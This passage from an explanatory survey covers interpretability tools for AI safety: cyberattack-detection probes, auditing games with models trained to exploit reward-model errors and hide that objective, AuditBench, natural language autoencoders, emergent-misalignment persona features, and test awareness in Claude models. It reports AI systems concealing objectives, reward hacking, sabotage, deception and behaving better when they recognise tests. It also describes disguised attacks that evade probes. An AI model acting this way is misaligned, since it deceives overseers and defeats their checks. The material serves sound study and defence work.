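In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Training on long prompts, which can run to a million tokens, raised the cost 22-fold, so the team looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

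| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Overall weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 2.04% |

When a probe averages over a million tokens, a short harmful request barely affects the result. The selected probe instead computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare.

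The probe works best as a filter. When it decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe is much weaker against attacks rewritten to evade detection. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues did not include an SAE probe in this comparison. In their results, probes missed almost every long attack or almost none depending on how they combined tokens, and better features alone would not have fixed the misses.

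*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system with a similar structure, which guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on raw activations screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separately trained language model. These two make partly different mistakes, so the combination is more robust than either alone. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on live traffic, and it needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single language-model classifier that reads everything. Over 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

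Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. After each reply, the model is given a short hidden instruction to say whether the exchange was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. The method uses this written answer rather than features or probes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5 it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It runs alongside the other classifiers and adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

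The people who built the probes knew SAEs well. Hoagy Cunningham, one of two lead authors on the Anthropic system, was also first author of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The team that built Gemini's probes included Nanda and several others who had worked on the negative results of 2025.

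## Auditing models that were given a hidden objective

The teams that built these monitors knew what they wanted to detect, so they could collect labelled examples of it. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives. The auditor doesn't know in advance whether there is such an objective or what it might be, and so can't label examples of it beforehand.

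This rules out linear probes, which usually beat SAE features at monitoring, for at least the first stage of an audit. With an SAE, an auditor can list the active features and look for any that seem out of place. If SAE features outperform simpler tools at any task, auditing is a likely one. The main alternatives are questioning the model and searching its training data.

Measuring whether an audit works requires knowing what it should find. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and ask people who haven't been told what the flaw is to find it.

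### A model that exploits its reward model

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). It concerns a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. In this method, a separate reward model learns to imitate human judgements and scores the chatbot's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

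The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this in general, whatever the errors happened to be:

1. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.
2. They wrote a large number of documents describing these errors, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and trained the model on them. This taught the model about the errors but did not make it exploit them.
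3. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors in its replies.
4. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. Before this step, the model readily said that it wanted high scores.

The finished model also exploited the five errors left out of the third step, as well as new ones that the researchers introduced only at test time. The 52 behaviours share only the claim that reward models score them highly. Anthropic therefore describes the model as having an objective, reward-model sycophancy, and not just a collection of habits.

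### Four teams and their access

One team trained the model in secret, and four other teams investigated it. After some open-ended work, each auditing team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain what caused it and list anything else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to state that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and identify those errors.

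The teams had different tools. A reader's notes on the study, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, record who could use what.

| Team | Access to the model | Training data | SAEs | Found the objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | API only | No | No | No |

All three successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the full list in that data, or prompt the model for all the information it could give about errors in reward models.

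The auditors found clues in several ways. They noticed many oddities while chatting with the model, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When asked about the chocolate, the model said only that it added depth of flavour. The model also rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. Auditors sometimes wrote the beginning of the model's answer, phrasing it as private notes on what not to mention, and in some cases the model continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. Some auditors also used SAEs.

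Team 4 had no data to search, and Anthropic concludes that access to the data was crucial. But Team 4 also lacked the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A commenter on Anthropic's announcement doubted that the team was as capable as professional jailbreakers. Its failure is weak evidence that nobody could have found the objective through conversation.

### The SAE route, step by step

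The best-performing team used SAEs, and found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The route has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt that hints at a problem without naming one. The team used inputs such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. Run the model on the prompt and list the active features.
3. Read the labels, or the texts that activate each feature most, and look for anything suspicious. The team found a feature for biases in reward models.
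4. Follow that feature to the training documents that activate it most. In this case they described the invented errors.

The last step worked because the feature's label was based on texts from the model's own training data, and those texts also explained the model's behaviour.

Auditing for a hidden objective is a more bottom-up use of an SAE than steering or monitoring. Zou and colleagues' procedure needs a concept to write stimuli from, and an auditor doesn't have one. Here the SAE supplied a list of candidate concepts, and a person picked one. But as with steering and monitoring, the team didn't need to know the mechanism.

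Anthropic's researchers were astonished that this worked, because it looked as though they had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. They later noticed a simpler explanation. The prompt and the incriminating documents both discuss unintended behaviour in AI systems, so a search for similar texts might also connect them. They tried the same prompt as a query in semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query. It found the documents equally well without using the audited model.

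### Eight techniques compared

After the game, the researchers compared eight auditing techniques, this time knowing the hidden objective. How well a technique worked often depended on how much the auditor already suspected.

Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why the model added it. Semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes. The SAE is more useful because, although most of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about cooking, some are about biases in reward models. The researchers turned the bias features on and off and showed that these features helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

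Keyword search would fail here too, because an auditor who has only seen a strange omelette recipe has no reason to search the training data for "reward model", the phrase that would find the documents. An auditor using an SAE only has to recognise a suspicious label on a list.

The omelette example is the best evidence in the study for features because it includes a causal test, which searching the data cannot provide. However, the researchers already knew which features to look for. A blinded auditor might have read a long list of cooking features without noticing the few about reward models.

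Two other techniques had the model write in different voices. In one, it wrote the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. In the other, it continued a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely. The model had learned to keep its objective secret when writing as the assistant, but not in these other roles. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the first technique revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. These rates are low, but an auditor can draw thousands of samples, and neither technique requires the model's weights.

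### Did the SAEs find the objective?

One team found the answer quickly using SAEs, but SAEs were not necessary. Team 3 succeeded without them, and semantic search also worked with the prompt that had led to the quickest success.

The training documents may also have made every technique easier. They stated the objective in words, so the model had learned a description of its own motive. One of the Anthropic researchers, replying to readers, pointed out that the model revealed information about the errors in 2.4% of samples when given an empty prompt. The researcher called this an artefact of training. Mixing the documents into the model's original training data would have brought the rate to about zero.

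An objective that a model learns by trial and error during reinforcement learning would come with no such documents. An SAE might then have no feature for it, and step 4 of the SAE route would fail. Another reader similarly suggested that much of the approach might fail in that case. Anthropic concludes that the work suggests promising uses of interpretability but doesn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

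The replication partly tests an SAE that was not trained on the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then trained it to exploit the errors and conceal the objective. They analysed it with a public SAE made for the ordinary Llama model. Among the 20 features with the most total activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, they found one that was active wherever the model exploited an error. It was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimal places, recommended films or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the documents.

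A single feature for such different habits suggests that the model had connected them internally. An auditor might still have missed it, because its label would probably have looked harmless. In the original Llama model, the feature is active mostly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and machine learning is only one of its topics. The researchers knew which behaviours to compare it with, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team uncover the objective. The two role-based techniques almost never worked on this model, so they may also depend on details of training.

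### Automated auditing agents

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't play the game again once they know the answer, whereas a language model can repeat it without remembering earlier attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes three agents, one of which investigates a model using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools.

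This agent solved the same auditing game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to success. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it in conversation.

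Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models than these rates suggest. The audited model was the one that had learned its objective from documents, so the objection that the documents made the task easier still applies.

Agents can also help find less subtle problems. In January 2026, Anthropic ran a blind game that included three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag any of the benign models. Anthropic had not trained the three models to avoid detection.

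### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

The researchers taught each behaviour to some models with chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and to others with 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalises confessions directly. Before this second round of training, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts. The stricter method reduced that to about 2%, as Sheshadri and colleagues report in a shorter account.

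The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it could chat with the audited model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
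| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of an automated behavioural test, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of these tools uses SAE features, and the best three don't use the model's internals. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model. The clearest exception was one model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The list of active features included ones for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But on the same model, two of the helper-assisted tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions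 about activations, succeeded in 14.

In other cases, the SAE provided useful evidence but the agent didn't use it well. On a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. It may narrow with stronger agents, since the auditor here was Haiku 4.5, a small model.

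The SAE tool was also more limited than the one in the original game. The agent received a fixed list of features from 50 general prompts, after another model had filtered out apparent noise. It could not run the SAE on a suspicious reply, as in the omelette example, or turn features on and off. The SAE was the public one for ordinary Llama and had not been trained on the documents. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against giving an agent a list of features, but it provides little evidence about how useful an SAE would be to a skilled auditor who can choose the prompts and intervene.

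Top-down methods had mixed results too. An auditor can steer towards a general concept such as honesty without knowing the hidden behaviour, but this made the agent less likely to succeed. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A different dense steering vector worked better. The researchers computed it from pairs of replies, one with an opening that invites confession and one with a neutral opening. On the models trained on documents with the milder method, it beat chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

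The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers trained the model as on which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the milder method, and in 22.2% of audits of models trained on transcripts with the stricter method. No tool raised the success rate on the second group by more than 2.1 percentage points. The model in the original auditing game learned about its objective from documents, so it was probably one of the easier cases.

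### How Natural Language Autoencoders work

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which introduces a method that produces sentences instead of features. The method jointly trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

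Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation, scaled to length 1. The first model, the verbalizer $V$, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description and contains the activation in place of one token's embedding. It writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor $R$, is a copy of the studied model's earlier layers, up to the one that $\mathbf{x}$ came from. It reads $z$ and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average error:

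$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(\mathbf{x})$$

A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) has to reconstruct the activation from a short text, whereas an SAE reconstructs it from a few features. As with an SAE, the loss does not reward explanations for being true or even readable.

To get readable text, the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many passages, then train both models on pairs of summaries and activations. At this stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for descriptions that let the reconstructor reproduce each activation more accurately, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. By the end, the reconstructions account for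 60–80% of the variance.

The verbalizer could have learned to encode information in a way that only the reconstructor can decode. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their parts. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An NLA can also steer a model. The researchers edit an explanation, reconstruct activations from the original and edited explanations, and add the difference to the model's activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a hungry rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation to change the rabbit to a mouse and to change the rhymes and food to match, and the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. As with feature steering, some results were garbled.

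The verbalizer's explanations contain many false statements. On a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. More training did not make false claims less common. These false claims are a disadvantage compared with an SAE, whose encoder is a simple calculation on the activation. A verbalizer is a whole language model, so it can add inferences that weren't in the activation.

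### NLAs and SAEs in the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the original auditing game. In earlier work, agents succeeded when their SAE had been trained on the same data as the audited model, and failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about reward models. In the new test, neither the SAE nor the NLA was trained on those documents.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if its report showed that the audited model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. The researchers varied which tools the auditor had and how much of the audited model's training data it could search.

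| Data the agent could search | Agents with an NLA | Agents with an SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Could find the cause, which no earlier tool had reliably done | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data, including the documents | No improvement, since search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Succeeded more often than the baselines | No reliable improvement |

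In a typical successful audit without data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA on the reply. Several explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known biases in reward models. The SAE showed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The data search results also show why keyword search depends on the auditor's assumptions. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often tried "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the data did worse because they tended to assume that the problem came from later training and searched that data instead.

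However, the comparison gave the NLA an advantage. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. The verbalizer may have drawn some of this from its weights rather than from the activation. An NLA trained on a later layer still mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so the output does depend on the activation to some extent. A true explanation is useful to an auditor either way, but the success is weaker evidence of what the activations contain than it first appears.

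The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the earlier rules had undervalued. The change seems fair, but it makes the results not comparable with the 13% and 42% from 2025. NLAs mainly helped agents identify the common cause of the model's odd behaviours, and didn't help them find significantly more of those behaviours. Neither tool was trained on the documents, but the audited model was, so the test still doesn't show whether an NLA could uncover an objective that no document described.

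### Use on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where nobody had planted a problem. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

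The explanations led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. This is stronger support than another interpretability result would be, because the researchers could check the data directly.

NLA explanations also suggested that Opus 4.6 often internally represented that it was being tested without saying so. Test results can be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the explanation for any of them indicated that the model thought it was being tested. More than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged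 two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. They made a dense steering vector by contrasting a prompt that says the model is being tested with one that doesn't. Measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting test questions to sound more realistic also tended to lower it. The measure works for comparing evaluations, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested. On one evaluation, the model mentioned the test more often than the NLA detected it, probably because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

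The compute an NLA needs limits how widely auditors can use it. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so running it on a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. SAEs and linear probes need so little compute that auditors might be able to run them over an entire training run.

The two kinds of autoencoder can also check each other. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with attribution, the kind of estimate Templeton and colleagues had used on the Kobe Bryant prompt. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they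 influenced the final answer more than the feature for the calculator's 92 did.

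## Using features to investigate production models and the effects of training

In the auditing games, someone planted the objective, so researchers could check the auditors' findings against it. A company about to release a model has no known answer to check against, but it usually has earlier versions of the same model. Comparing the internals of two versions, which researchers call model diffing, can reveal what training changed.

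### Model diffing with features

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a model before and after fine-tuning in four steps:

1. They ran both versions on the same prompts and passed the activations through the same SAE.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[f_i(\mathbf{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[f_i(\mathbf{x})]$$

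3. They steered with the features near the top of the ranking. They treated a feature as a cause if adding its direction to the original model produced the new behaviour and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced it.
4. They read the texts that activated those features most.

Other teams read the labels before steering. Either way, steering takes the most compute, since each feature requires generating many new answers and grading them with a language model. The ranking reduces millions of features to a number that a team can feasibly test.

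Using the same SAE before and after training assumes that the model's directions stay mostly unchanged. If training teaches the model a new concept, the SAE may have no feature for it. Wang and colleagues could make this assumption because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn one set of features from the activations of both models.

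Models can also be compared more loosely without access to their weights. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes converting documents into feature activations to compare what successive OpenAI models write. One trend was towards nuanced answers that acknowledge trade-offs. The same approach found a quirk in the training data of Tulu-3, an open model: maths prompts in a special format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct". The method reveals habits in the text, not how the model produces them, but anyone can check the Tulu-3 result by sending the model such a prompt.

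### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered earlier in 2025. When Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

The OpenAI team found that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. When a user needed money quickly, the model fine-tuned on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not lead to such suggestions. To measure the effect, the researchers used 44 prompts and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

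The diffing used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on middle-layer activations from GPT-4o's pre-training data. The 1,000 features whose activation rose most were then tested by steering with each one, at strengths adjusted so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features had particularly strong effects on misalignment.

The most effective was the "toxic persona" feature, which ranked tenth. In the pre-training texts it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it is also strongly active on jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice.

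The toxic persona feature had the tenth-largest rise in activation. None of the nine features above it made the final ten, but the features ranked 340th, 401st and 573rd did. The size of the rise is therefore a rough filter, and a team that read only the top few labels could have missed all the features that mattered most.

The researchers used these results to build an explanation. During pre-training, the model learns to write as many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that is an easy way to make the training answers more likely. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model becomes broadly misaligned.

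Some of the evidence for this account doesn't depend on the SAE. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, rewarding them for bad answers. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to characters from well-known jailbreaks, such as "AntiGPT". The models trained to give correct advice mentioned such personas on far fewer prompts.

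But the label "toxic persona" doesn't fully describe what happened. Steering with that feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire feature did make it less accurate. Obviously wrong training answers tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong ones tended to activate an understatement feature. No single feature's effect matched any fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviours. Wang and colleagues think explaining how the features combine may require studying circuits, the part of the bottom-up programme that model diffing skips.

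*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), by a team in Anthropic's fellowship programme, independently reported similar features in versions of Llama and Qwen. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues also found them when they diffed four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the ones most responsible for the features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the characters come from pre-training.

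OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activation decreased most after training on bad advice. Several relate to the persona of a helpful assistant, and steering showed that they contribute to aligned behaviour.

### Could a difference of means have found it?

Once researchers know which behaviour they want to study, they can look for its direction without an SAE. Soligo and colleagues (2025) did this for emergent misalignment at about the same time. They subtracted a model's mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned answers. Adding this vector made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. The dense vector can therefore control the behaviour in much the same way as the toxic persona feature.

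The SAE contributed the explanation by giving the OpenAI team separate features for villains, satire and understatement, each with texts to read. The team got the idea of personas from these. It reports making faster progress this way than with simpler representation engineering. That is the team's impression rather than the result of a controlled comparison, but it fits Templeton and colleagues' argument that SAEs are mainly useful for finding directions.

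Both methods start from a model that is already misaligned, so the direction they find might be a by-product of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also argues that each such experiment needs a control in which researchers intervene on a random set of directions of the same size. Otherwise they can't tell whether the persona directions matter or whether disturbing that much of the activation would have changed the behaviour anyway. The paper also notes that earlier work found persona and style entangled, which is a reasonable concern here because so many of the listed features involve sarcasm.

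### Early warning and repair

Wang and colleagues found that the change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Even a single prompt was enough to tell these models apart. The researchers therefore asked whether the feature could give warning before the misaligned behaviour appeared.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. Misalignment showed up in their tests when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero.

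A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests gave similar results. It scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a model trained without cheating. In further tests, the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

These results are encouraging, but the team already knew which feature to watch, because they had identified it using a behaviour they could measure and steer for. To see what would happen without that knowledge, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, leaving out the prompts that bring out misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. Someone reading those 100 labels might well have become suspicious, but would have had no known behaviour to test the suspicion against. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how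 well the method would work in that case. They also call their study a relatively straightforward audit, since the fine-tuning was narrow and its effects were blatant.

The model trained on insecure code was easy to repair. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and using 120 examples of correct health advice instead cut it to 0.5%. After longer fine-tuning, the model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. The health advice seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other topics without fully undoing the original training.

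Neither repair used the SAE. The feature helped diagnose the problem, but anyone who suspected the training data could have fixed the model the same way.

### Latent attribution: ranking features by their effect

The features whose activations rise most do not necessarily cause the behaviour, so two of the researchers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), later ranked features by an estimate of their effect on what the model wrote, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their method is closely related to the attribution that Templeton and colleagues used on the Kobe Bryant prompt.

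They take a prompt to which the model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well. For a given response, let $L$ be its log-loss, which is higher the less likely the model is to write that response. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\mathbf{x}_t$. If the researchers replaced the activation's component along $\mathbf{d}_i$ with its average value, the loss would rise by roughly

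$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

They average this over the tokens of the prompt, once for the bad response and once for the good one, and subtract. Then they average the differences over many pairs of responses.

Suppose the activation lies 3 units further along a feature direction than average. If the gradient along that direction is −0.2 for the bad response, then $\delta = 0.6$, so removing the excess would make the bad response about 55% as likely. If the gradient for the good response is 0.1, then $\delta = -0.3$, and removing the excess would make that response more likely. The feature's score is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. Another feature could be just as far above its average but would score zero if the model's response didn't depend on it.

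The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the change, so the researchers checked the top 100 features by steering with them in two models. One model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of responses for the first and 148 for the second. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could change the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

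Attribution also needs only one model to find candidate features, which helps when no suitable earlier version exists. It still needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it can only explain problems that someone has already noticed.

The formula doesn't use the SAE's encoder, so it scores a direction whether or not the corresponding feature is active. The SAE supplies about two million candidate directions, and the researchers select among them using the behaviour they want to explain.

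The same feature ranked first for both models. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, but steering with it produces aggressive and sometimes violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. An investigator who looked only at the activating texts would probably have labelled it "political commentary".

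### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of being tested

In the OpenAI studies, the researchers knew what the models were doing wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, instead investigates whether the model behaved well because it recognised tests, including when it didn't say so. The question arose because, as training went on, the model said more and more often that it was being tested, and in those cases it rarely did anything harmful.

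The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other versions, then compared an early version with the final model. On tests for misaligned behaviour, several of the ten features whose activation had risen most were related to fakery.

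The most useful comparison used synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Here the researchers measured activations only on the prompts. The rise therefore can't come from the model reacting to its own remarks about being tested. These are the ten features that rose most:

| Rank | Feature label | Who wrote the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
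| 1 | Fake or suspicious content | A person |
| 2 | AI refusal and cautious response language | A language model |
| 3 | Word fragments and partial tokens | A language model |
| 4 | Structured document formatting | A language model |
| 5 | Harmful "how to" instruction requests | A language model |
| 6 | Colons after JSON field names | A language model |
| 7 | End of polite requests and grateful messages | A language model |
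| 8 | Prompt injection attempts | A language model |
| 9 | Machine-generated text | A person |
| 10 | JavaScript, TypeScript or React code | A language model |

It is easy to pick out features from a list like this that fit one explanation. Two of the ten labels suggest that the model recognises artificial scenarios, and they are the only two written by people, who replaced the automatic labels for features they found interesting. On other tests, two more features of this kind rose, one for fictional content and one for the rationalist movement and AI safety. But a feature for sexual role-play also rose, ranking first on a test about financial crimes and fourth on one about blackmail. It did not fit the explanation, and the researchers left it out of the experiments that followed.

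They did have evidence from a method that uses no features. Logit diff amplification exaggerates whatever distinguishes a new model from an old one. If $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ stands for a model's scores for each possible next token, the researchers generate text from

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{new}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and $\alpha = 1$ doubles the difference between the two models. The amplified model's outputs identified the tests as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5's did, and often sooner. In one scenario, only the amplified model's output mentioned a test.

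### What happened when researchers suppressed the features

To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted 14 different vectors from the model's activations at every token. Ten were SAE feature directions: the four that had risen in training and six more, such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were dense steering vectors, each computed from a single pair of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." The two sets weren't completely separate, because the team found some of the six extra features by looking for directions similar to the dense vectors.

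| Test | Unsteered: mentions a test | Unsteered: misbehaves | Suppressed: misbehaves |
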